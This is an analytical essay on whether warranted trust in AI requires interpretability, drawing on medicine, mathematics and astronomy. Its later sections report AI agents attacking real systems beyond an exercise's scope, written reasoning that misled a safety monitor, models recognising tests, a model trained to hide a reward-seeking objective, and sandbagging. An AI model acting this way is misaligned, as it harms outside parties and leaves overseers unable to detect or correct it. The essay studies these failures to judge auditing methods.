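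His verdict is right, but it seems to conflict with a theory that defines a reliable algorithm as one that is right most of the time. The best way to reconcile them is to treat the test as weak evidence. The difference between the two sets might have been facial expression or the occasion of the picture, and it might not exist in the next set. The other indicators are needed to show that a score like this one is weak evidence.

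Reliabilism also differs from the idea of warranted trust. In its simplest form, it counts a belief as justified if the algorithm is reliable, even if the believer has no evidence of that. The patient who trusts an excellent model because of its expensive interface would therefore have a justified belief, although she lacks the evidence the indicators can provide.

### Running the model at will

Shen (2022) makes a bolder claim in *Trust in AI: Interpretability is not necessary or sufficient*. He describes four levels of access to a model. At level 0, a person doesn't know the model exists. At level 1, she knows about it and may see some of its inputs and outputs. At level 2, she can run it on any input but can't see inside. At level 3, she can also understand how it works. Shen holds that level 2 is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability, which level 3 adds, is neither.

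At every level, people judge a model by what Shen calls behaviour certificates. Each one pairs evidence with a conclusion about how the model behaves, such as "The model found 94 of 100 tumours in scans that were not in its training data, so it will find about 94 per cent of tumours in similar scans." Some certificates come from the design alone. If a model's structure ignores the order of its inputs, its answer can't depend on their order. Shen would grade certificates on correctness (whether the conclusion follows from the evidence), relevance to what the user wants, and whether people can understand them. A certificate would score low on correctness if a developer tested a model on one hospital's scans and concluded that it would do well at another hospital.

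He argues that level 2 is sufficient. Like Jacovi and colleagues, he thinks people trust a model to keep a particular contract, and he requires the contract to concern measurable behaviour. Someone who can run the model on any input can measure any behaviour, so she can assess any contract without looking inside the model.

This holds only in principle, because a person can run the model on any input she chooses but not on all of them. There are more than 10 to the power of 631,000 possible greyscale images of 512 by 512 pixels with 256 shades, so she has to choose a sample. If nobody can collect the cases that matter yet, such as scans from a machine that is not on the market, she has to infer the model's behaviour from other cases. Shen accepts this and says that testing may take enormous effort. He also admits that moral requirements can be hard to state as measurements, but he would rather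 solve that problem than fall back on interpretability.

The claim that level 2 is *necessary* is wrong as it stands. Someone who compared a forecasting model's predictions with the weather every day for ten years would have excellent reason to trust it without running it. Shen also concedes that reading a simple model can be enough. Anyone who reads Rudin's three rules knows what they predict for every defendant, but needs data to find out whether the predictions come true. Shen makes a better case for the narrower claim that understanding alone is poor evidence when a model is complex. Programmers test software even after reading the code, and he cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned readers about bugs in code he had proved correct but not tried.

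Interpretability is still useful in Shen's account, mostly for finding faults. An analysis of one image classifier found that it used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. That finding lets a tester predict errors on pictures of sauce without a spoon, which they might otherwise never have thought to try.

Several of Shen's everyday examples involve devices that their users don't understand but the engineers who designed them do. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients gradually stop checking their pulse after receiving a pacemaker. These examples show that not everyone who trusts a device needs to understand it, but they leave open whether people can have warranted trust in something that *nobody* understands.

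### Drugs, dogs and people

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, says in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work. They use the drugs because randomised trials have shown that patients benefit. Alex John London argues for putting accuracy first in medicine, citing aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

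In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which patients receive the drug. The two groups then differ only by chance in age, diet and everything else, including things nobody has thought of. If the treated group does much better, the drug is almost certainly the reason, however it works. A hospital can test a scan model in the same way, by choosing at random which patients' doctors see the model's output and comparing how many cancers the doctors in each group catch in time. This is more useful than testing accuracy alone, because an accurate model doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it.

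For decades nobody understood how aspirin worked, yet trust in it was warranted, which counts against the claim that somebody must understand a system before it can be trusted. The comparison with AI has limits, however. Even when a drug's mechanism is unknown, pharmacologists usually know its chemical structure and which doses are dangerous. The drug also remains the same molecule, whereas a developer can change a model overnight. Finally, a trial tests a drug for a particular illness at a particular dose. A model that reads scans has a similarly narrow job, but no trial could cover everything that people ask a chatbot.

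Shah adds that a doctor may not need an explanation for the decision in front of her. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die within a day, when it is too late to treat him. The doctor needs to call the family, and for that it is enough to know that nine of the model's last ten such predictions were right. Shah also mentions a model of hospital deaths in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. He worries that doctors who learned this would stop using an accurate model. They might, but it would also be useful for them to know that the model partly reflects what the staff already believe.

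Wood (2026) turns to animals in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, which is mainly about military AI. His general claim is that trust "does not demand transparency, and arguably never has", and he supports it with Malle and Ullman's four headings. If a targeting system has worked in every test, under many conditions, soldiers can call it capable and reliable without seeing inside it. If it also holds back whenever a target is unclear or civilians are near, they can call it ethical, though the word is a little awkward for a machine. That covers every heading except sincerity. People also trust one another under all four headings, although nobody can see into another person's mind.

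Wood thinks trust depends much more on familiarity than on understanding. He wants people who work with opaque systems to see themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs. A Labrador trained for hunting and one trained to guide a blind person will both fetch an object on command, but the hunting dog will bolt after it while the guide dog keeps its owner safe. A handler who took part in the training knows what to expect and can often sense when the dog is about to misbehave. Wood wants handlers to attend an AI system's training, try to trick and break it, accompany it into the field and help repair it. They would also be responsible for what it does.

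This is sensible practical advice, and much of it amounts to testing, but it is less convincing as an argument about warranted trust. Wood observes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals act as they do. But he concedes in a footnote that owners are not always as good at predicting what their pets will do. Familiarity may therefore have raised their trust beyond what the evidence supports.

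Dog handlers also have advantages that handlers of AI would lack. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years, and a frightened dog usually looks frightened. Wood himself says that AI systems fail for different reasons, such as programming errors or data an enemy has tampered with, and that a single fault can spread across a whole network of machines. A handler might not notice such faults.

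The comparison with people has a similar weakness. In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers point out that nobody inspects the 100 billion or so neurons in a colleague's brain before trusting her. Even the reasons she gives may be a story she has unknowingly made up afterwards. People cope by questioning one another, raising objections and checking whether the answers are consistent. Chater and Myers recommend treating AI systems the same way.

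But we know a great deal about a stranger before she says anything. She has roughly our needs and fears, and she probably grew up with similar norms. If she is a surgeon, she could lose her licence for careless work. This helps us predict when she is likely to fail, for instance when she is exhausted or has money at stake. We therefore have a rough understanding of how she makes decisions, which is often enough, so trust in people is not a clear example of trust without clarity. We have no such background knowledge of an AI system. A court can fine the company that built it, but the model has no career to lose. Chater and Myers accept part of this reply. They say that people trust one another partly because they share a cognitive architecture and similar experiences, and that a capable AI system could pass every round of questioning and still be unreliable or deceptive.

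The drug trial is therefore the most useful of these comparisons for AI. It works the same way whatever is inside the thing being tested, and it doesn't depend on shared motives or a handler's intuition.

### Checking the answer instead of the pathway

Sometimes people can check an AI system's answer directly, so they don't need to trust the system. If a program factors 8,051 into 83 times 97, anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the two numbers, regardless of how the program found them.

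In 2026 mathematicians began to receive much harder results that they could check in this way. In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those the standard methods give. Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the proof came with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

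A proof written for Lean, a program that checks proofs, spells out every step in a formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions or earlier steps by fixed logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result depends only on the proof's contents, so even if nobody understands the neural network that wrote a proof, the proof has to meet the same standard as one written by a careful professor.

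People still have to trust the logical rules, the kernel and the computer that runs it. But the kernel is small enough for experts to study, and programmers have written independent versions of it. People also have to check that the formal statement means what the conjecture means, by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. If the formal definition of a "game" accidentally ruled out every game, a proof that all games have some property would be valid but worthless. People therefore need clarity about the statement and the kernel, but not about the system that found the proof.

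This approach works only where someone can specify exactly what a correct answer is and then check for it. No program can prove that a shadow on a scan is a tumour. A doctor can find out with a biopsy, but she won't order one if the model classifies the scan as clear, so a missed tumour may be found only years later. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

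A proof is an unusual output because it is itself a reason to believe its conclusion. A mathematician who follows it learns why the theorem is true, even if she never learns how the AI system found the proof. She would accept the same proof from a system with a terrible record. A diagnosis without an explanation gives a doctor no such reason, so she has to rely on the model's record.

### Who answers for an opaque instrument?

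Scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work that they can't check themselves. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that this is acceptable because scientists can hold each other responsible for careless or dishonest work, and that opaque AI undermines this arrangement. Instruments fit into it as long as somebody understands them. For example, a biologist who can't explain how her microscope works trusts the engineers who can.

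If a neural network is essentially opaque, no engineer fully understands it, so Koskinen concludes that scientists who use it rely on it blindly. Nobody can take informed responsibility for the value judgements built into its workings, which might include how many false alarms to accept for each tumour it catches. One of her examples is a small, brightly coloured patch that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. When the patch is in view, a classifier labels the scene a toaster, whatever else is there, and it is not entirely clear why. Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque tools, but objects that they don't distinguish trust from reliance or say who is responsible.

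In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that responsibility doesn't require full understanding. Parents don't know how a three-year-old's brain produces his behaviour, but they are commonly liable for the damage he does. Researchers don't fully understand how they reach their own conclusions either, so on Koskinen's standard no scientist could take responsibility for her own work. Peters thinks it is enough that developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He also warns that Koskinen's standard would seem to excuse AI companies from responsibility for their products.

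The example of the parents shows that people can be liable for something they don't understand, but liability isn't evidence. A neighbour who knows that the parents will pay for a broken window has no better reason to think his window is safe. The example of the researcher is stronger. Koskinen answers it by saying that scientists must justify their claims publicly, whatever happens in their heads. Peters responds that people often construct such justifications afterwards, and that software can produce similar explanations for a model's outputs. But readers can check whether the data support a published argument's conclusion, much as they can check a proof, without knowing how the author thought of it. A neural network's prediction alone gives them no argument to check.

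Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, answers Koskinen with a counterexample from science. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system if tests have convincingly shown that it is reliable for the task at hand, and if the researchers who ran the tests deserve trust. AlphaFold2's predictions can be tested because laboratories can determine protein shapes independently. In a regular contest called CASP, competitors predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can train a system on the answers.

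The words "for the task at hand" matter because AlphaFold is unreliable on some tasks. Chemistry World reports that a team at the US National Library of Medicine tested it on proteins that can switch between stable shapes. Among those it had not seen before, its methods correctly identified only one in seven. AlphaFold2 also attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, which helps biologists decide which parts to use. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) notes that predictions often contain extensive regions with low scores. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) goes further than Ortmann, arguing that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge even though it is strongly opaque.

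Ortmann's answer is convincing, but it keeps much of Koskinen's view. Scientists can still trust the people who tested the system and hold them responsible, and those people can explain and defend their tests. The testers can also measure how many false alarms a system gives for each case it catches, and a laboratory that accepts that balance can take responsibility for it. But nobody can vouch in this way for how the system will behave in conditions unlike those of the tests, so Koskinen's worry about blind reliance still applies in those conditions.

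### Agreement between independent methods

Scientists sometimes have no known answer to test a method against. When the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, produced the first image of a black hole in 2019, there was no earlier picture to compare it with. The telescopes collect only sparse data, which fit many different images. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe how astronomers responded by using several imaging methods that make different assumptions. The astronomers accepted the ring because it appeared across the methods. In later images of the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, the positions of bright spots on the ring varied with the method, so they treated those details as artefacts.

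The official images didn't use machine learning, but Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could trust opaque AI on similar grounds. Its developers should train it on varied data, track possible biases and test it on objects that astronomers have already studied by other means. When it goes beyond what they have studied, its results should also agree with those of independent methods.

The easier case is one where people can check the results, as they did in a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images. First, 11,482 volunteers identified 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train a neural network. The network then found 2,487 new candidates, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Nearly a third remained unconfirmed, but the search was still useful because the scientists didn't have to rely on the network alone for any of them.

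PRIMO, a machine-learning method that produced a version of the 2019 image about twice as sharp, is harder to trust. Its developers trained it on 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes, and it uses patterns in them to add detail finer than the telescopes can resolve. Astronomers have no independent way to check that detail. PRIMO also relies on a mass estimate partly derived from the earlier analysis of the same observations, so its agreement with the earlier image is weaker evidence than it looks. PRIMO is not a deep neural network, and its algorithm is not especially opaque. Astronomers understand it better than they understand the asteroid finder, but they have less reason to believe the finest details it produces.

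Doboszewski and Elder point out that errors in astronomy are unlikely to harm anyone, and they see good reasons to prefer interpretable models in criminal justice. Errors in a hospital do harm people, so it is especially important there to check whether an apparent second opinion is independent. If two companies trained their scan models on the same images, both models may have learned the same mistake, and a doctor would learn much less from their agreement than from a biopsy.

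## When does a good record fail to justify trust?

An error-free run on 3,000 old scans justifies trust in the hospital's model only if the hospital can accept a failure rate of one in 1,000 and next year's scans resemble the old ones. Some AI systems can also distinguish a test from real use, and more tests of the same kind can't solve that problem. These weaknesses are the best argument that trust in some systems requires clarity about how they reach their decisions.

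### Rare failures

The hospital's figure comes from a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. Suppose a model fails on a share p of cases. It passes one test case with probability 1 − p, and all of n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants to rule out every value of p that would give the model less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all n cases, 5 per cent being the conventional threshold. The highest failure rate it can't rule out is therefore the one at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

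With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the hospital would need about three million clean trials, which would take 41 years at 200 scans a day. A single failure in n trials would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The bound also holds only if the trials are independent. If the 3,000 scans came from only 300 patients, and the model tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the hospital effectively has closer to 300 trials and a bound of one in 100.

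Passing the test is also weaker evidence when many models take it. A model that fails on one scan in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 scans without an error. If twenty companies each submitted a model this unreliable, at least one would probably pass, and the hospital might buy it.

Whether one in 1,000 is low enough depends on how much harm a failure does and who might catch it. Radiologists miss far more than one tumour in 1,000, so a hospital could be satisfied with that rate. Aviation regulators demand that an aircraft system fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical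 Real-Time Software* (1993). Engineers therefore also examine the design, the code and how the programmers worked.

Examining a design can show how a system will behave in cases that nobody has tested, because one finding may cover a whole class of cases. Suppose an insulin pump's code caps every dose at ten units, and engineers confirm that nothing in the program can bypass the cap. They then know that the software will never order more than ten units, even in situations that nobody has tried.

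Researchers can rarely make such findings about large neural networks, because they understand too little of them to show that a harmful behaviour is absent. But engineers can put the dose cap outside the network, between the network that suggests doses and the pump that delivers them. Then they only need to understand the cap. This works for insulin because doctors can say in advance which doses are dangerous. It works less well for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because no short rule separates its dangerous answers from its safe ones.

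Testers can also look for rare failures by choosing cases that seem likely to cause them, which is usually faster than sampling at random. If they find none, however, they can't apply the rule of three, because cases chosen for their difficulty are not a fair sample of ordinary ones.

### Changed conditions

Even a very low bound applies only to cases like those in the test. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in Maryland. They measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a patient with pneumonia than to one without. It did so 93 per cent of the time on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only about 82 per cent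 of the time on X-rays from a third hospital network, in Indiana.

The network could use the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue for pneumonia, which was no help in Indiana. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the NIH, and a network could tell the two hospitals' images apart more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Ranking the patients by hospital alone would have scored 86 per cent on the same measure. The researchers confirmed the explanation by changing the mix of training images. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on X-rays from those two hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

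More X-rays from the original hospitals would not have exposed the problem, but one set from elsewhere did. The case therefore supports wider testing at least as much as it supports looking inside the network. The researchers also learned from maps of the image regions that influenced the network's scores. The maps highlighted the corners, where radiographers place metal markers that differ between hospitals. A hospital can use such clues to identify which changes to worry about before it has results of its own.

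In another medical case, wider testing would probably have failed too. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that used patient records to predict who would die of pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the models consisted of readable rules, and one rule was that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that acted on the rule would have sent these patients home, without the care that had lowered their risk.

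Old records from any hospital with the same practice would have supported the rule. A randomised trial could have revealed the danger, but perhaps only after patients with asthma had died. A doctor who read the rule could see the danger at once. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see. This is strong evidence that seeing inside a model is valuable. The same difficulty arises whenever people act on a model's predictions and change the outcomes it was predicting, which also happens in lending and policing.

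### Systems that can recognise a test

The scan model gives the same output for the same scan, whether a tester or a doctor submits it. By contrast, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and fully controlled the car's pollution only during the test. More laboratory tests would therefore have produced the same good results. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

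Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but language models can learn to detect signs of a test without anyone intending it. This matters most when they work as agents, carrying out long tasks by operating other software. Two investigations in 2026 tried to find out what such agents had taken to be real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models attacked real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July the company said the models had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones, because they kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what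 Claude said it believed".

The models' reasoning differed a good deal between incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. An unreleased research model tested its surroundings and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. It later noticed a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so the good outcome may have been luck.

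Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence it had met during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated evidence as real at only about 1 per cent of its steps. The researchers also edited the transcript to make the surroundings look more real, and let the model continue from the point where it had committed to its plan. It then said that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs. Only a direct statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time.

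What Mythos 5 wrote about its situation had little effect on what it did unless it expressed complete certainty. It would therefore be too generous to excuse the attack on the grounds that the model thought it was in a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also had an incident with the same model in July 2026. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it targeted a software maintainer unconnected with the exercise, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

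Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the case in a simulation. They edited the model's notes to include up to 16 clarifications that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four, the model usually said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Testers who had only asked the model which actions were wrong would have received reassuring answers.

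### Why a clean result can mislead

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises, several times each. Mythos 5 attempted to attack an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none of its 300. By the rule of three, the failure rate of Opus 5.5 is below 1 per cent. Since the 300 runs used only 100 different exercises, a more cautious bound is 3 per cent.

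Even the cautious bound assumes that Opus 5.5 behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested for alignment (acting as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of runs, whereas the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers couldn't determine whether the newer models were better behaved or only better at recognising the test.

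A test record can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32 per cent of its runs, but in 89 per cent it correctly said that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful with targets it believed were real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This advice is sensible because Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated.

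Results also vary widely with the design of the test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in 33 per cent of runs, about a hundred times the rate the institute found for attempted attacks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic also counted lesser steps such as faking an identity and used an automated tester that tried to provoke misconduct. Neither figure estimates how often the model would misbehave in ordinary work, because nobody knows how often such situations arise there.

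In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's misleading written reasoning made misconduct harder to detect. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which uses another AI model to look for misconduct, over the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

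Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, those sentences indicated that the surroundings were real. This might mean that the model's reasoning concealed doubts, but the tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. The investigators learned more from editing transcripts and rerunning the model. This is a form of behavioural testing, but it needs far more access than a customer has.

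### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In a real incident, nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to judge how well a method of investigation works. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by giving a model a secret objective. They trained it to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even when this made its answers worse for users. For example, the model learned from invented research documents that the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and it began adding chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective.

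Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it.

The result suggests that an auditor with only a customer's access may miss a serious problem, although four teams are a small sample. It is weaker evidence that auditors need to understand how a model reaches its decisions. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data included documents about what the graders liked, so a team could find strong clues by searching text without understanding any of the model's computation. A more inventive behavioural test might also have succeeded. The researchers found that the model would disclose its objective if they made it write the user's side of a conversation,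 because it had been trained to keep the objective secret only when writing its own side.

Later experiments have not shown that tools for looking inside a model are clearly better. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent different tools for finding hidden behaviour in 56 models. The 14 kinds of behaviour included excessive deference to users and a secret political loyalty. Tools that read the models' internal activity sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts and collected the replies. However, these prompts only reveal behaviour that at least one of them triggers, so they can miss misbehaviour that occurs only in rare circumstances.

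The UK AI Security Institute studied a different kind of concealment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, which might lead a tester to think that a dangerous model is harmless. One team trained some models to sandbag, and another tried ten ways to identify them but couldn't reliably tell them from honest models. Behavioural tests failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. A little further training on a correct answer restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it would cause false alarms.

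### Amodei and Nanda on finding deception

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers need a check on their models that doesn't depend on behaviour. Developers train a model until it behaves well, so its good behaviour may show only that it has learned what they reward. Amodei compared interpretability to a test set, data developers keep out of training to measure a model fairly. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, and feared that extremely powerful systems would arrive before then.

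Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied to this argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). He accepted that a capable deceiver might pass behavioural tests, but argued that tools for looking inside a model also have serious faults. They capture only part of the model's computation and introduce errors, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't tell whether the model is honest or the tool missed something. Nanda still thought the research worth doing, as one of several imperfect safeguards.

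Amodei argues mainly that testing is not enough, and Nanda argues that interpretability won't be enough either. These positions are more compatible than their titles suggest, and the evidence from 2026 supports both. Anthropic audits all its models before release, but the audits did not reveal that Mythos 5 had problems this severe. When the company later examined the model's internal activity, knowing what to look for, it found only weak hints.

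An imperfect tool can be valuable if it makes different mistakes from the behavioural tests. Suppose the tests miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time, and an internal examination misses it 30 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, both methods will miss it only 3 per cent of the time. If the examination misses every dangerous model that the tests miss, the figure stays at 10 per cent. Amodei's hope for an independent check is therefore reasonable, but researchers have to show that the check is independent, unlike the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account of its own situation.

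### Where testing is enough

Tests alone can justify a hospital's trust in the scan model, even if nobody understands the network. The model can't detect when it is being tested, the doctors can tolerate an occasional failure, and the hospital can test the model on local scans and repeat the test whenever the scanners or the model change.

A model that decides which patients go home needs more than a good record, because using it may change the outcomes that made it look accurate. The hospital should run a careful trial or choose a model that doctors can understand. If even one failure in a million would be unacceptable, ordinary testing will almost never provide enough evidence. Engineers then have to understand the model or a limit placed around it, such as a cap on insulin doses.

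The case for examining how a model reaches its decisions is strongest for language models that act on their own with access to real systems. They can recognise some tests, and their tasks are too varied for anyone to sample properly. Until interpretability tools can supply the missing evidence, nobody has good grounds for trusting such an agent with unrestricted access where a failure would be disastrous. People can have better grounds for trusting the restrictions placed on it, because engineers can inspect and test restrictions such as isolation from the internet without understanding the model. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated in this way, as intended.

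The people who need clarity in these cases are auditors, engineers and some doctors. A patient gains nothing from reading the pump's code if competent engineers have checked it. The failures of testing therefore support only the loose reading of the claim about warranted trust, that *somebody* must understand the system, and only for some systems.

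## If experts understand a system, why might they be unable to explain it to the public?

Suppose researchers eventually trace every step by which the hospital's scan model turns an image into a diagnosis. The patient still wouldn't understand the model, even though its developer would, and in the scenario of unexplainability she never could. That scenario is more plausible if the developer has to teach her the whole decision pathway, which is much harder than telling her what she needs to know before deciding whether to ask for a biopsy.

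### Barriers to explaining

The most obvious barrier is a lack of background knowledge. If the developer says that a unit in the network responds to dense edges, the patient may not know what a unit is. A full course in machine learning would take her years, but people can often learn enough for a particular purpose much faster. Members of citizens' juries, for example, learn enough to judge a technical policy by questioning experts for a few days.

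Even a patient with the right background would struggle to find the time to follow an AI system's reasoning. At ten seconds a step, a pathway of 10,000 steps would take her about 28 hours. She might also understand every step and still lose track of the argument. In an essay for the OECD, Cartwright, of Oxford University, warns that putting what an AI system has learned into human terms may produce reasoning that is dense even if each part is clear.

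Some knowledge is hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and observed that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and a radiologist may see at once that a shadow is harmless but struggle to explain why. Tacit knowledge matters less in this scenario, because researchers who have traced a pathway step by step can write it down. Only their feel for which steps matter might be tacit.

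Experts also misjudge what other people know. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) describes an engineer who has to explain a random forest to a doctor. A random forest is a model that combines the results of many decision trees. Doctors already know the value of a second opinion, so the engineer could start by comparing each tree to a colleague with an opinion. If he doesn't think of this, he may start with the mathematics and confuse her, even though she knows enough to follow a better explanation.

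Finally, an expert may simplify an explanation so much that it becomes false. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explaining Explanations to Society* that a proper explanation must be both understandable and true to the model. A simple formula that only imitates a neural network's outputs is not true to the model. They thought that methods at the time mostly gave developers technical explanations and did not answer the public's "why" questions.

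Explanations of a whole pathway do face a conflict between being understandable and being true, but experts who understand a model can at least check whether a simplification would mislead their listener. A developer explaining a scan result to a patient can safely leave out the thousands of steps that detect edges in the image. If she left out that the model relies on a pen mark, the patient would misjudge how far to rely on the result.

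### Explaining as a search for common ground

Truong and colleagues argue that an explanation can fail even without most of these barriers. In their mathematical model, the explainer and the listener are honest, want the explanation to succeed and communicate perfectly. They share some knowledge, and none of the explainer's knowledge is tacit. Their only difficulty is finding the knowledge they share before they run out of time.

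The explainer's knowledge is a network of N concepts, including the one she wants to explain. The listener knows K of the others, but neither the explainer nor the listener knows which. The explainer brings up one concept after another until she reaches one the listener knows. She can then lead the listener from that concept to the one she wants to explain, and the explanation succeeds. In the basic version, every concept links directly to every other, so she can try them in any order.

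If an explainer knows N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, the expected number of attempts to find a shared one is N/(K + 1). For example, if she knows 300 concepts and shares 10, there are 299 besides the one she is explaining, and 289 of those are unfamiliar to the listener. If she tries them in random order, the 10 shared concepts divide the unfamiliar ones into 11 groups, with an average of 289/11, or about 26, in each. On average, she therefore tries about 26 unfamiliar concepts before reaching a shared one on about the 27th attempt, which matches 300/11.

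With only one shared concept, the expected number of attempts rises to 150. An extra shared concept helps most when there are few to begin with. Going from one to two cuts the expected number by 50, while going from ten to eleven cuts it by about two. If N doubles and K stays the same, the expected number doubles.

Each attempt also takes time and effort, so the explainer has to decide whether to go on. She weighs the time and effort of the next attempt against its expected benefit, which is the value of a successful explanation multiplied by the chance that the listener shares the next concept. Since she doesn't know K, she has to estimate this chance, and every failure is evidence that she and the listener have less in common than she thought.

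Suppose she has no idea how many concepts they share, so she considers every value of K equally likely. Her first attempt has a one in two chance of success. If it fails, the second has a one in three chance, the third one in four, and so on. (A slip in the paper's algebra makes its figure for the second attempt very slightly lower.) If success is worth 20 times the effort of an attempt, she should give up after 19 failures, because the next attempt would have only a one in 21 chance. Yet if they actually share ten of the 299 concepts, there is about a 51 per cent chance that she will fail 19 times in a row and give up, even though both people behaved sensibly and had enough in common.

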